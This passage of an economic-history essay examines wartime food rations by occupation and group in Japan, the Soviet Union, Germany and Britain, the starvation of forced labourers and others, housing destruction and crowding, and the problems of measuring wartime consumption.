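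The free market supplied much of the difference. *Nutrition Surveys* (Howe 1946), an occupation memorandum, shows that in February 1946 people in Nagoya bought about a quarter of their calories on the free market, and people in Osaka about a third. Farm families grew most of what they ate and got less than a quarter of their calories from rations.

The body weights confirm that the cities suffered more, but they also suggest that some people were eating more than they reported. In August 1946 about 30 percent of the people examined in Tokyo weighed at least 10 percent less than the Japanese standard, compared with 18 percent in rural areas. Months on the recorded diets would probably have caused more weight loss. Families also had good reason to underreport illegal purchases to government interviewers, and farmers had similar reasons to hide part of their harvest.

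Symptoms linked to poor nutrition, such as anaemia and lost knee reflexes, were common in the countryside as well as in the cities. In May 1946 the surveys found at least one symptom in 29 percent of rural people and 38 percent of people in the eight cities. Rural families had more calories, but a diet of grain and potatoes with very little meat, fish or milk did not keep them healthy.

The occupation authorities also studied coal miners and found that output per man had fallen from 14 tons to 5.3 as the miners' diets worsened. The review gives these figures as tons per day, which must be a mistake for tons per month. Hunger probably caused part of the fall, but Japan had also neglected its mines for years and lost the Korean and Chinese labourers it had forced to work in them.

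At times families received only imported soy flour, maize flour, wheat flour or sorghum for a week or more. Many did not know how to cook these foods, and some of the foods needed more fuel than rice, when fuel was also scarce. Diets improved after the good harvests of 1946, and by May 1947 a new school lunch programme was giving extra protein to 5.5 million children.

### Would millions have starved?

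A common claim is that millions of Japanese would have starved in the winter of 1945–46 without the surrender and American food. The effects of the surrender and the food should be assessed separately, because the war could have ended without Japan receiving food imports.

If Japan had surrendered but received no imported food, the worst danger would have come after the winter. The December and February surveys show that people in the cities were living mainly on the autumn harvest and eating about as much as in the last summer of the war. Imports made the greatest difference between May and August 1946, when Tokyo's ration rose by 500 calories a day. Without that increase, people there would have had about 1,320 calories a day in August, as little as in the hungriest of the other cities.

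Even small shipments could help a great deal if they were concentrated in the cities. The occupation brought in 100,000 tons of American wheat as a reserve. This was less than three days' food for the whole population, but it could have given a city of 4 million people an extra 500 calories a day for more than five months. Without imports, many more people would probably have died in the cities by the autumn of 1946. But about half the population lived in the countryside, where diets held at about 2,000 calories a day, and townspeople could still trade with farmers. The surveys do not support a death toll in the millions from the lack of imports alone.

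Hunger deaths were not counted. Early in the occupation, many bodies were found in streets, parks and railway stations, and newspapers blamed starvation. Nobody knew the causes of death, so the occupation authorities ordered the Japanese government to pass a law providing for autopsies.

The danger would have been far greater if the war had continued. American forces had just begun to attack the railways. The Survey calculated that 650 bomber flights carrying 5,200 tons of bombs could have cut the network into five isolated zones. That was about an eighth of the tonnage dropped on Japan in July 1945, though bombers would have had to repeat the attacks every month. Coal could then not have reached the trains, and rice could not have reached the cities. In July 1945 people in the surveyed cities were getting only about 300 to 700 calories a day outside the ration. Some 25 million people were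 still living in towns after the evacuations, and if rations had stopped for months, millions could have died. Many would have fled to the villages first and had to share a very poor harvest.

This scenario also requires the Japanese government to keep fighting through the winter. The Survey thought that Japan would have surrendered before 1 November, and certainly before the end of 1945, even without the atomic bombs or the Soviet attack. But it made that judgement after the event, and its task was to measure what air power had achieved, so the judgement is far from certain. Of the civilians it interviewed, 64 percent said they had reached a point where they felt unable to go on with the war, and a quarter of these blamed shortages of food and other goods. But they had no way to make their government surrender. A famine with millions of deaths was a real possibility if Japan's leaders had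 fought on into 1946 while the Americans destroyed the railways, but unlikely if either had stopped sooner.

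## Who was fed first: rations by work and usefulness

The Soviet Union and Germany gave more food to people who did heavier or more important work. Britain gave most adults the same basic ration and let them buy as much bread as they wanted. Usefulness explains much of the difference between a miner's ration and a clerk's, but it is a poor guide to who starved. Governments also used food to keep their own people's support, and the German government denied food to groups it despised even when it needed their labour.

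### Soviet ration cards

The Soviet government began rationing food in Moscow and Leningrad in July 1941. By November it guaranteed bread and sugar in every town. People in 43 industrial towns, and workers at many factories elsewhere, also had cards for meat, fish, fats, grain and pasta. Goldman notes that teachers and medical staff qualified for this wider range of foods wherever they lived. By 1945 rationing covered 80.6 million people, according to the historian Elena Zubkova.

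Thompson's January 1942 telegram from the American embassy, *861.5018/50*, lists the rations that would apply from 1 February. The calorie figures are rough estimates that assume 240 calories per 100 grams of bread.

| | Bread (grams a day) | Other foods | Calories, full ration | Calories, half of the other foods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence workers | 800 | as for manual workers | 2,750 | 2,350 |
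| Other manual workers | 600 | including 2.2 kg of meat a month | 2,300 | 1,850 |
| Office workers | 500 | a third less | 1,750 | 1,500 |
| Adult dependants | 400 | about a quarter as much | 1,150 | 1,050 |
| Children under 12 | 400 | about a quarter as much | 1,150 | 1,050 |

The last column is closer to what people received. Thompson reported that in January the authorities issued only about half of the foods other than bread, and that the lower categories did worst. Even the full ration gave adult dependants, who had no job, much less than the 1,560 calories a completely inactive woman needs. The top category included scientists and technicians as well as heavy labourers, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *End of Rationing*.

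Families reduced these differences by sharing food. A manual worker with two dependants brought home 1,400 grams of bread for three people, or about 1,120 calories each. Factory canteens also fed dependants and evacuees, according to a review in H-Soz-Kult. But a worker at an ammunition factory in Chelyabinsk complained in March 1943 that the canteen took his grain coupons and gave him cabbage or stewed turnips. He wrote that five to seven sick people were dying every day in the factory's dugouts.

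### Leningrad's bread ration

In besieged Leningrad the authorities cut the bread ration five times between early September and 20 November 1941.

| Bread, grams a day | 18 July 1941 | 20 Nov. | 25 Dec. | 24 Jan. 1942 | 11 Feb. | 22 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in hot workshops | 1,000 | 375 | 500 | 575 | 700 | 700 |
| Other workers and engineers | 800 | 250 | 350 | 400 | 500 | 600 |
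| Office employees | 600 | 125 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
| Dependants, and children under 12 | 400 | 125 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 400 |

At the lowest point, the daily bread ration provided at most 600 calories for most workers and 300 for everyone else. It probably provided less, because Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Blockade Diary* describes the bread as heavy, sticky and damp, with only a little flour in it. Other rationed foods arrived rarely and in tiny amounts.

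A worker's ration card was so valuable that many people took factory jobs to get one. Leningrad had about 750,000 workers before the war. At least 200,000 of them had left by October 1941, but more than 830,000 people held workers' cards. About as many held them in December, when most factories were closing for lack of electricity. Managers let people keep their cards although there was little work for them.

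The larger ration did not reliably save workers in Leningrad's arms plants. Between 25 and 34 percent of workers starved to death at the Kirov works, which made tanks, and about 35 percent at another large plant. On the higher estimates of the city's deaths, between 34 and 42 percent of all inhabitants starved. Most arms workers were men, who starved sooner than women, and their work used more energy. More than half of the starvation deaths at the Kirov works came in March and April 1942, after the government ordered it to resume making ammunition. Nobody starved at a linseed-oil factory, because the workers ate the factory's stocks.

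### German rations and the energy cost of work

In April 1943 the British government gave Parliament a list of rations in Germany and occupied Europe, printed in Hansard under the title *Enemy and Enemy Occupied Countries Food*. The table converts the German figures from ounces and adds a calorie estimate.

| Grams a week | Bread | Meat | Fat | Calories a day from these foods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
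| Normal consumers | 2,270 | 355 | 200 | 1,090 |
| Night workers | 2,835 | 555 | 225 | 1,370 |
| Heavy workers | 3,655 | 710 | 300 | 1,780 |
| Very heavy workers | 4,650 | 950 | 565 | 2,470 |
| Aged 10 to 20 | 2,610 | 395 | 270 | 1,300 |
| Aged 6 to 10 | 1,700 | 395 | 270 | 990 |
| Under 3 | 1,105 | 200 | 130 | 570 |

Potatoes added about 425 calories a day for a normal consumer. Children under 3 also received about five litres of whole milk a week, which provided about 475 calories a day.

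In Germany, a man in a very heavy job got about 1,400 calories a day more than a normal consumer. By the FAO's factors, a 70-kilogram man uses about 1,250 more calories doing heavy work than light work. The supplement therefore did little more than replace the extra energy he used, and a miner could be as hungry as a clerk who ate half as much. Such differences in rations do not show that a government valued miners' lives more.

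Germany applied similar scales in the occupied west, where it wanted coal. A Belgian miner could buy 3,800 grams of bread a week and an ordinary Belgian 1,560. In France the figures were 4,170 and 1,930.

Japan also gave larger rice rations to people doing hard physical work such as mining. A 55-kilogram man doing heavy work needs about 3,400 calories a day, three times what the standard ration of 330 grams of rice provided, so a modest supplement could not keep a miner working at full strength.

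### Britain's equal ration

Britain's equal ration worked because a miner could buy more bread and potatoes and eat in a canteen. Small children and expectant mothers received extra milk and vitamins for reasons unrelated to their current output. The 1940s Experiment's *Rationing in the UK* (2022) reproduces an official booklet that lists cheap extra milk for disabled children who could not attend school and so missed the milk handed out there.

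The British government also set rations by work when it controlled a person's whole diet. In June 1945 it allowed German prisoners of war about 2,000 calories a day if they did not work and 2,900 if they did, according to Hansard (1945).

### Why concentrating food can raise output

The economic case for unequal rations depends on the energy people need before they can do any work. Suppose 100 workers have 240,000 calories a day between them. Each needs 2,000 to stay alive, 200 more to get to the factory and back, and another 1,000 to work a full shift. Someone who gets only 500 of that last 1,000 can work half a shift.

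| How the food is divided | Full shifts of work a day | What happens to the workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 calories each | 20 | All survive and do a fifth of a shift |
| 3,200 for 33 workers, about 2,000 for the other 67 | 33 | All survive, and 67 stay at home |
| 3,200 for 75 workers, nothing for the other 25 | 75 | 25 starve |

Concentrating the food on fewer workers while keeping everyone alive raises output from 20 shifts to 33, because 67 people no longer use energy travelling to work. Letting 25 people starve raises output to 75 shifts, because the 50,000 calories that had kept them alive provide the energy for 42 more.

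Starving people to raise output therefore works only under narrow conditions. If the food supply later rises to 320,000 calories, a factory that kept all its workers alive can produce 100 shifts, while one that let 25 die can produce only 75 unless it finds replacements. The calculation also leaves out the work dependants do without pay, such as queuing, cooking and looking after children, and the food that workers share with them. Real workers can also keep going for weeks on too little food by losing weight, so an employer may not notice the effects of underfeeding them until they collapse.

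### Feeding forced labourers by performance

In July 1944 more than 5.7 million foreign civilians, 1.9 million prisoners of war and about 400,000 concentration camp prisoners were working in Germany. Spoerer (2001), in *Zwangsarbeit unter dem Hakenkreuz* ("Forced Labour under the Swastika"), calculates that they made up almost 26 percent of the workforce. On paper, most foreign civilians had the same legal status as German workers, but officials and employers had wide discretion over the quantity and quality of their food. Western Europeans generally fared much better than eastern Europeans. The National WWII Museum's *The Experience of Eastern European Forced Laborers in Germany* attributes this difference to the Nazi racial hierarchy, which ranked Slavs only slightly above Jews and Roma.

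According to a statement in the Nuremberg trial records at the Mazal Library, "Eastern workers" (the German term for civilians from the Soviet Union) had a smaller basic ration than Germans and received no supplement for long or night shifts. To get them a supplement for heavy work, an employer had to make a special application identifying the worker as a Soviet civilian, and the supplement was considerably smaller than a German's.

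Prisoners of war also ate according to their nationality and their work. According to Hansard (1945), British prisoners in the summer of 1944 received on average about 330 grams each of bread and potatoes a day. With the other foods listed, this came to roughly 1,600 calories, although the amounts varied with their work. Red Cross parcels added to this when they arrived.

According to the Nuremberg statement, the rations of Russian workers in 1941 and 1942 were so low that it was almost impossible to put them to work. Many firms protested, and the authorities gradually raised the rations from early 1943. German industry had good reason to emphasise its protests after the war, but the economic argument for higher rations was sound, because an employer who feeds a man just enough to survive still buys most of the food a working man needs and gets almost no work from him.

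German managers and officials also tried to use food as a punishment. After Italy made peace with the Allies in September 1943, Germany captured hundreds of thousands of Italian soldiers and put many of them to work. At the end of February 1944, the German High Command passed on an order from Hitler to introduce "performance rations" for them. Bildung NS-Zwangsarbeit's *Orders and letters* explains that companies had to grade the men's food by their work and cut the rations of whole work units that performed unsatisfactorily. Companies could judge performance themselves, but the order threatened consequences if they did not apply the system. Some had already begun to apply it on their own initiative.

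Rations of this kind differ from a supplement for heavy work, which gives a worker energy before he needs it. In the example above, a man with 2,700 calories can do half a shift. If his employer cuts his food by 250 calories because he has done too little, he can do only a quarter of a shift the next day, and a second cut of 250 leaves him unable to work. The cuts can make him work more only if he had the strength to do more and chose not to.

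Most of the Italians were not in that position. Many had arrived malnourished and ill, and they received less food than civilian forced labourers. The cuts weakened them further and reduced their output. Bildung NS-Zwangsarbeit attributes Hitler's order largely to a desire for revenge, although the High Command justified it by citing employers' complaints about poor work. Soviet managers risked the same downward spiral when they cut the rations of workers too weak to meet their targets.

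### Did food follow usefulness?

Officials could describe three different policies as feeding the useful. A government that cares only about output feeds people according to the work they can do and gives nothing to those who will never work. A government that needs political consent also feeds people who could turn against it, and the families of its soldiers and workers. A government that favors a protected group can give very different rations to two people who do the same work, and an outsider's skill may not save him.

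The need for output best explains why Soviet workers received more food than dependants, and why eastern workers in Germany received better rations from 1943. German racial policy was the same before and after that increase, but labour had become scarcer. Eastern workers still received less than Germans in the same jobs because of the group they belonged to.

The Soviet state's need for political consent explains the bread ration for dependants better than its need for output does. Four hundred grams a day was not enough to live on, but it took a great deal of grain from a state that was short of food for its soldiers. Those soldiers, however, would have had less reason to fight for a government that gave their children nothing. Goldman points out that hungry people had helped to overthrow the Russian government in 1917, while the much worse hunger of the Second World War produced no mass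 protests. She gives the state's food policy much of the credit. Harrison likewise thinks that unfairly shared burdens undermined the Russian war effort in the First World War.

The German government worried about consent too. In March 1942, before the largest cut in rations, the Nazi Party told its speakers that the new rations would affect morale, so more propaganda was needed (*Dealing with Cuts in German Rations*, German Propaganda Archive, 1942). Retired Germans received the normal consumer's ration although they produced nothing for the war, and small children received milk that workers could not buy. Consent and membership both help explain this, because the old and the young belonged to the national community the Nazis claimed to serve, and their relatives worked in the factories and fought at the front.

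Group membership mattered most in the occupied countries. In the parts of Poland that Germany had annexed, Germans and Poles whom the authorities considered "loyal" received full German rations, while other Poles and Jews received about half as much. In Latvia in 1943, according to *Food Rations on Paper*, Latvians' rations were a third to a half as large as those of Germans, who also had their own, more reliably supplied shops. Latvian workers suffered particularly because they had neither the time nor the money to use the black market, though a system that fed people by usefulness should have fed them relatively well.

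It is harder to say whether officials owed their privileges to their usefulness. In Leningrad about 15 percent of Communist Party members starved in the first half of 1942, roughly half the rate for the whole city, and Party headquarters had plenty of food. Officials were useful organisers, but so were the engineers, who received only a worker's bread ration. Party membership is the likelier explanation, although many members were ordinary workers who may not have shared the leaders' advantages. History Revealed's *The stomach for the fight* describes similar inequality between Nazi leaders and other Germans.

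### People whom usefulness did not save

The starvation of psychiatric patients in Germany appears to be the clearest case of feeding by usefulness. In November 1942 the Bavarian interior ministry ordered its asylums to give better food to patients who did useful work, at the expense of those who only needed care. Some asylums put the others on a diet of boiled vegetables with almost no fat, and many died within months. Across Germany and Austria, the Nazis killed about 200,000 psychiatric patients and disabled people by gas, drugs and starvation.

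But the Bavarian order also protected patients with war injuries or age-related illness, whether or not they could work. These patients had families or a military record that made their deaths politically awkward. The asylum diets saved very little food, since patients were a tiny part of the population. The Nazis had already decided that people with hereditary mental illness did not belong to the national community, and this explains the killing better than the official reason, which was the patients' lack of output.

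Psychiatric patients also starved in places without such a policy. At Matsuzawa Hospital in Tokyo, patients were confined with only the official ration to eat, which is enough to explain the deaths.

Germany let about 2 million Soviet prisoners of war die before it made much use of their labour, although many were young men who could have worked in its mines. It accepted their deaths because it ranked them low in its racial hierarchy. The expectation of a quick victory cannot fully explain the deaths, since Germany had also expected a short war in 1940 and had kept its French prisoners alive. Germany later judged some of the Soviet survivors worth feeding because it was short of labour.

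The murder of Jewish workers is the strongest evidence against usefulness as a general explanation. In December 1941 Seraphim, the armed forces' expert in Ukraine, asked who would produce anything there if the Germans shot the Jews, let the prisoners die and starved the cities. In September 1942 General Curt von Gienanth, the military commander in occupied Poland, warned that about 300,000 of the region's roughly one million industrial workers were Jews, about 100,000 of them skilled. He asked for time to replace them. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, rejected the protest, and Gienanth soon lost his post. In November 1943 the SS shot about 42,000 Jewish prisoners in two days at camps near Lublin, although many of them were making goods for the German forces.

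The SS spared some Jews for work, but usually only for a time. Spoerer describes a young Hungarian woman who arrived at Auschwitz in 1944 and escaped immediate murder because she was selected for forced labour. Conditions in the aircraft factory where she worked were bearable, but she grew steadily weaker. She barely survived a forced march before the war ended, and died after Allied troops freed her.

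## Housing losses and overcrowding, 1940–1950

The Second World War destroyed about a fifth of the homes in Germany and Japan, and less than 2 percent of those in Britain. Bombs and ground fighting caused only part of the housing shortage. Governments also stopped nearly all house-building, and tens of millions of people moved to find work or safety, crowding into the homes that remained. The housing shortage lasted far longer than those of food and clothing, but it barely shows in the figures for wartime consumption.

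### The houses nobody built

Britain entered the war after a building boom. According to Hansard (1975), builders in Great Britain completed 358,700 homes in 1937, adding almost 3 percent to a stock of about 13 million. They then worked on airfields, camps and arms factories. *Works and Buildings* (Kohan, 1952), the official history of wartime construction, gives the figures for England and Wales.

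| Year to March | Homes completed |
|---|---|
| 1935–38 (yearly average) | 334,405 |
| 1939–40 | 195,962 |
| 1940–41 | 42,498 |
| 1941–42 | 9,841 |
| 1942–43 | 9,577 |
| 1943–44 | 5,768 |
| 1944–45 | 5,613 |

At the prewar rate of building, England and Wales would have gained about 1.6 million more homes in the five years to March 1945, seven times as many as bombs destroyed there. That overstates the loss, since the boom would probably have slowed anyway. Bowley's *Britain's Housing Shortage* (1944) estimates more cautiously that, without the war, the growing number of families would have needed 425,000 extra houses between 1939 and 1944. Hansard (1943) reports that Great Britain completed 172,588 in the first four years of the war, mostly houses begun before it. The gap of about 250,000 is still slightly larger than the number of homes destroyed. Houses also decayed because owners could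 not maintain them, as The Spectator's *Britain's Housing Needs* pointed out in 1945.

In the area that became West Germany, builders completed 177,000 homes in 1937, but only 116,000 in 1939 and few over the next ten years. Harrison estimates that Soviet investment fell to zero in 1942, which left little for permanent housing.

The Japanese government estimated at the end of the war that the country was short of 4.2 million homes. Air raids had burned 2.1 million, and the authorities had pulled down 550,000. Another 1.18 million would normally have been built during the war but were not. People returning from overseas needed 670,000, and the government subtracted 300,000 to account for the war dead.

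### What counted as destroyed

British officials recorded 4.7 million damaged houses, but they counted a house again each time a bomb damaged it. In *Arithmetic of Stress*, a chapter of an official history published in 1950, Richard Titmuss estimated that a quarter of these were repeats. On that basis, the war damaged or destroyed about 3.75 million different houses in the United Kingdom, or two in every seven, including only 222,000 beyond repair.

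The best-known German figure uses a broader definition that includes heavily damaged homes. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found in *Strategic Bombing Surveys* that 3.6 million German dwellings, about 20 percent, were "destroyed or heavily damaged". For England and Wales, Hansard (1959) gives 218,215 houses destroyed and 544,858 severely damaged, together 6 to 7 percent of homes there. If "severely" and "heavily" meant roughly the same thing, the share of homes destroyed or badly damaged was about three times as large in Germany as in England and Wales. Comparing the German figure with only the destroyed houses in England and Wales would make the German share look twelve times as large.

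The German count is also less reliable than the British one. German History in Documents and Images' *Map of Wartime Destruction in German Cities (1947)* comes with a warning that nobody had carried out a complete, uniform survey.

The Soviet figures come from the Extraordinary State Commission, which the government set up in 1942 to record war damage. It reported that the occupied territory had lost 1.2 million of its 2.6 million town houses and 3.5 million of its 12 million village houses. The commission counted buildings, and a town building could hold many families. It was also preparing reparations claims, so it had a reason to overstate the losses. If homes were distributed across the country in proportion to population, the loss was about 14 percent of all Soviet housing.

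*The Impact of Urban Evacuation in Japan during World War II* (Plung, 2021) reports that the Japanese authorities demolished 614,000 houses to create firebreaks, a fifth of all houses lost. This implies a total loss of about 3.1 million houses, whereas the government estimated 2.65 million. With 73 million people and about five to a household, Japan would have had some 14.6 million homes before the war.

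| | What was counted | Homes lost | Share of prewar homes | People made homeless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Beyond repair | 222,000 | under 2% | 2.25 million by June 1941, most of them temporarily |
| England and Wales | Beyond repair or severely damaged | 763,000 | 6–7% | |
| Germany | Destroyed or heavily damaged | 3.6 million | about 20% | 7.5 million |
| Soviet Union | Buildings destroyed | 4.7 million | about 14% | 25 million |
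| Japan | Burned or demolished | 2.65–3.1 million | 18–21% | perhaps 13–15 million |

The last Japanese figure is based on an assumed five people per house and includes people who had already left the cities. Plung writes that air raids made "over a million" people homeless, which is far too low given that more than two million houses burned.

Before the war, British planners expected each ton of bombs to kill or injure 50 to 72 people, and they provided hospital beds accordingly. In practice, a ton dropped on a large city killed or injured 15 to 20 people but drove about 115 out of their homes, 35 of them permanently. Titmuss found that scientists and ministers had both overlooked homelessness, and its scale surprised the authorities.

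Bomb damage was concentrated in particular cities and districts, so national averages understate it there. About three quarters of London's 2.2 million dwellings suffered some damage, according to Hansard (1945), and in Bermondsey, near the docks, only four houses in a hundred escaped. In Plymouth, bombs destroyed 8 percent of the houses and left another 16 percent uninhabitable until at least mid-1944.

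### Crowding in Japan

In January 1944 the Japanese authorities began clearing firebreaks through cities, often giving residents a week or less to leave. The demolitions displaced more than 3.5 million people, and many received no other home. One woman with two small children lost her house because the army was clearing everything within 200 metres of the prime minister's residence.

Air raids drove millions of people out of Japan's cities. By Plung's count, over ten million people, a seventh of Japan's population, left between February 1944 and August 1945. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated 8.5 million, about a quarter of the urban population. Tokyo's population fell from 6.8 million to 2.8 million.

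The rural population grew from 42 to 52.5 million. With a quarter more people in the same houses, the average person in the countryside had a fifth less space, although bombers had hardly touched the villages. Some places were much more crowded, such as a village in Nagano with 6,500 inhabitants that took in more than 4,300 schoolchildren from Tokyo. *The Geography of Wartime Demographic Change* finds that in 1945 the population of the rural prefectures around the big cities was about 20 percent above its prewar trend. More remote prefectures gained much less.

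Most people who left Japan's cities arranged their own evacuation. The government encouraged people to leave, but many neighbourhood associations, which controlled rations, treated leaving as desertion. When American leaflets warned that bombers would attack Aomori, the residents fled. The associations refused to feed them until they came back, and most had returned by the time the bombers struck.

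The Survey concluded that rural communities had generally received evacuees well. But Plung, who used the Survey's own interviews, describes villagers calling evacuees "traitors" and "hangers-on" and blaming them for food shortages. The interviews suggest that the Survey's conclusion was too favourable, although they cannot show how common such hostility was.

Some evacuees returned to the cities in 1946, but the countryside remained crowded because about 6.6 million soldiers and settlers came home from overseas.

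### Soviet factory towns

Many Soviet evacuees moved with their factories to already crowded towns in the Urals, Siberia and Central Asia. Official statistics for 1940 imply that Soviet towns had between 6 and 7 square metres of floor space per person, including kitchens and corridors. If a town with 6.5 square metres per person grew by half without new housing, the space per person would fall to about 4.3 square metres. The newcomers lived in barracks, in corners of other families' rooms, and in dugouts roofed with timber and earth.

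Crowding was more dangerous because these towns lacked basic services. Many homes had no running water or sewers, so people carried water from street pumps and used outdoor latrines. Factories got coal and electricity first, and barracks were often bitterly cold. With little fuel, soap or hot water, people could not keep themselves and their clothes clean, and lice spread typhus from bunk to bunk. The authorities responded with bathhouses, quarantines and delousing stations. Filtzer found that this crowding contributed to the first wave of deaths behind the front.

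### Hostels and shelters in Britain

Britain moved workers on a smaller scale and housed many of them in hostels. By 1944 hostels for farm workers in England and Wales had more than 34,000 beds, mostly in requisitioned houses. Planners did not always know where workers would be, and in March 1942, by Kohan's account, only about 4,500 of 12,225 beds in newly built farm hostels were occupied. Rehousing people who had lost their homes could take a long time. The first contract for hostels for bombed-out workers in the ports dates from April 1942, and the builders did not finish until June 1943.

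Crowding also harmed health in Britain. In the winter of 1940 scabies and other skin diseases spread, and the government feared a typhus epidemic, which never came. Exhausted parents and their children slept on makeshift bedding in shelters and on basement floors. Between 1940 and 1943, 1,386 babies suffocated in their beds or cots, 426 more than expected at prewar rates. Titmuss links the extra deaths to these sleeping conditions.

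### Slow recovery

Housing shortages can outlast food shortages, since one good harvest can end a food shortage but even Britain's prewar building boom added less than 3 percent a year to the housing stock. The area that became West Germany lost between 2.34 and 2.5 million flats, according to *New Residential Buildings in Lübeck (September 1955)*, published by German History in Documents and Images. At the 1937 building rate, replacing them would have taken 13 or 14 years, with no additional homes for refugees. In 1949 Lübeck was short of 25,000 to 30,000 flats for about 245,000 residents, 40 percent of whom were refugees or expellees. Berliners averaged 8 square metres of residential space each in 1946, half as much as in 1939.

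In June 1947 the American military government predicted that it would take about thirty years to repair the damaged dwellings in the areas it controlled, and at least forty to restore the prewar standard for a larger population. *Audit of Defeat* cites this forecast as an example of how badly contemporaries misjudged the economy. West German industry had more plentiful and modern equipment on the eve of its revival than ever before, so it could recover long before housing did.

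Estimates of the West German housing shortage around 1950 range from 5 to 7 million homes. Country Studies gives the highest figure, citing 10 million dwellings for 17 million households. A 1950 law provided large subsidies, and annual completions rose from about 218,000 in 1949 to 560,000 in 1955. Even at the 1955 rate, closing the gap would have taken 9 to 12 years, whereas most West Germans could eat their fill by the early 1950s.

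East Germany gave priority to industry. It still lacked 1.2 to 1.4 million flats in 1949, and in 1953 it built 1.8 flats per 1,000 inhabitants, compared with 10.3 in West Germany (German History in Documents and Images).

By the end of 1951, builders in England and Wales had rebuilt only 42,390 of the 218,215 destroyed houses, although new homes on other sites also eased the shortage. The government had also put up tens of thousands of temporary prefabricated houses. Clothes rationing had ended in 1949, and food rationing continued until 1954, though the British had enough calories throughout. In Japan, diets began to improve with the 1946 harvests, but homes did not outnumber households until the 1960s. Soviet towns had about 7 square metres of floor space per person in 1950, roughly as little as before the war.

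### Why consumption figures miss the loss

National accounts measure housing consumption by the rent people pay, or by an estimated rent if they own their home. Britain, Germany and Japan all controlled rents, which would otherwise have risen steeply in crowded towns and raised the cost of living. Because the controls kept official rents down, housing looked almost as affordable as before the war, although some families could not find any.

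The accounts also treat a bombed house as lost wealth and do not subtract its value from consumption. If a bomb destroys a house worth £500 that lets for £25 a year, recorded consumption falls by only £25 a year. When a house is not built, investment is lower, but consumption is lower only in later years, when the house would have been earning rent. Replacing lost belongings counts as new consumption. By the end of 1945 British households had claimed £86 million for possessions lost or damaged in the war, more than half of what the country had spent on furniture and furnishings in 1938. A family that replaced a burned table was no better off than before the raid, but the accounts recorded the purchase in full.

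Moving people can cause severe crowding without changing the national average number of people per home. For example, two towns might each have 100 identical homes and 400 people. If bombs destroy 10 homes in the first town and 200 of its people flee to the second, the second town goes from 4 people per home to 6. The average across both towns rises only from 4 to about 4.2, entirely because of the destroyed homes.

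| | Homes | People | People per home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each town before the raids | 100 | 400 | 4.0 |
| First town afterwards | 90 | 200 | 2.2 |
| Second town afterwards | 100 | 600 | 6.0 |

Measured at fixed rents, housing consumption falls by 5 percent because 190 of the 200 homes remain. But three quarters of the people now live in homes that are 50 percent more crowded than before.

If rent made up a tenth of household spending, the permanent loss of less than 2 percent of British homes would have lowered recorded consumption by under 0.2 percent. Destroyed housing therefore accounts for almost none of the 16 percent fall in British consumption by 1943. On the same assumption, Germany's loss of a fifth of its homes would have lowered recorded consumption by only about 2 percent.

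## Measuring and comparing the losses since 1945

National accounts barely registered the destruction of housing, and they measure other wartime losses badly too. Prices are a poor guide when the government fixes them, shops are empty and borders move. Economists have revised the figures for the war economies several times since 1945 and still disagree about whether American civilians gained or lost.

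### From Allied surveys to Soviet archives

When the war ended, Allied officials had good data on their own countries and could study German and Japanese records. They mostly wanted to know what bombing had achieved and which countries had made the most weapons. In 1946 Raymond Goldsmith, a former head of economics and planning at the American War Production Board, valued every country's munitions at American prices. His figures for 1944, which Harrison reprints, were $42 billion for the United States, $17 billion for Germany, $16 billion for the Soviet Union, $11 billion for Britain and $6 billion for Japan. These figures help explain who won the war, but they don't measure what civilians gave up.

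The Soviet Union published very little data on its wartime economy. Nikolai Voznesenskii, its chief wartime planner, released a few percentages in a book at the end of 1947, and no new data appeared until the 1960s. Western economists had to make their own estimates. Abram Bergson estimated Soviet national income at 1937 factor cost, which values goods by the labour and capital used to produce them and so removes the effect of sales taxes and subsidies. Richard Moorsteen and Raymond Powell built a yearly series on the same basis, which implies that Soviet output fell by 44 percent between 1940 and 1942. After the Soviet archives opened, Harrison rebuilt the accounts and found a fall of about a third.

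Harrison's corrections of 1988 had already changed the ranking of national efforts. Historians had generally believed that Britain mobilized much more of its economy than the United States, and Carroll had concluded in 1968 that Germany did not match Britain's peak until 1944. Carroll had mixed net and gross income, counted repayments of prewar defence loans as British war spending, and compared spending for financial years with income for calendar years. She had also divided German war spending by output plus net imports. Applied to Harrison's figures for 1943, that method would lower the German share from 76 to 66 percent.

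With these errors removed, Germany matched the Soviet Union by 1943, and the United States gave up a larger share of its own output than Britain did.

The countries rank differently when compared by labour. In 1943 the armed forces and war-related industries employed 54 percent of the Soviet working population, 45 percent of the British, 38 percent of the German and 35 percent of the American. Harrison credited productive arms factories for the large American output from relatively few workers. The economist Alexander Field has since disputed that there was an American production miracle, in a book that Rockoff (2025) considers persuasive.

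Barro and Ursúa (2008), in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, extended the comparison to 24 countries with yearly figures on consumption per head. They corrected Angus Maddison's widely used output series, which had drawn a straight line through Germany's collapse between 1944 and 1946.

### Why wartime prices mislead

Statisticians calculate real consumption by dividing household spending by a price index. If spending and prices both rise by 10 percent, consumption has not changed. Price controls can make the index too low. If prices have actually risen by 20 percent, the same 10 percent rise in spending means that consumption has fallen by about 8 percent.

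Sellers can raise the true price of a product without breaking the law by making it worse. If a pair of shoes still costs $5 but lasts one winter instead of two, its price per winter of wear has doubled, but the price index shows no change. The economic historian Hugh Rockoff found signs of declining quality even in fuel oil, coal and gasoline. In a passage quoted by the Independent Institute, he took this as evidence that evasion of American price controls was everywhere.

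Some goods disappear altogether in wartime. A family that cannot buy a $150 refrigerator may spend the money on restaurant meals instead. Its recorded consumption is the same, although it would have preferred the refrigerator. Prewar figures can have this problem too. Winkler (2015), in *Feast or famine*, found that price controls significantly distorted what German households ate even before the war, so 1939 is not a normal baseline for measuring German losses.

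Black markets can make estimates of consumption too high or too low. If a household buys eight loaves at the legal price of 1 mark and a ninth from a black-market dealer for 10, it spends 18 marks. A statistician who divides that total by the legal price will record 18 loaves, twice the true number. One who counts only legal sales will record eight, one too few.

Recorded prices leave out the time people spend queuing. If a worker who earns a dollar an hour waits an hour for a dollar's worth of meat, the meat has cost her two dollars. The Cato Institute's *Let's Not Romanticize World War II Price Controls* reports that one American civilian had to visit seven stores to find soda.

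A change in territory can lower a country's average consumption even if nobody consumes less. If a country of 60 people who each consume 100 annexes a region of 40 people who each consume 50, average consumption drops from 100 to 80. Barro and Ursúa avoid this problem by linking the old territory's growth rates up to the change with the new territory's growth rates afterwards.

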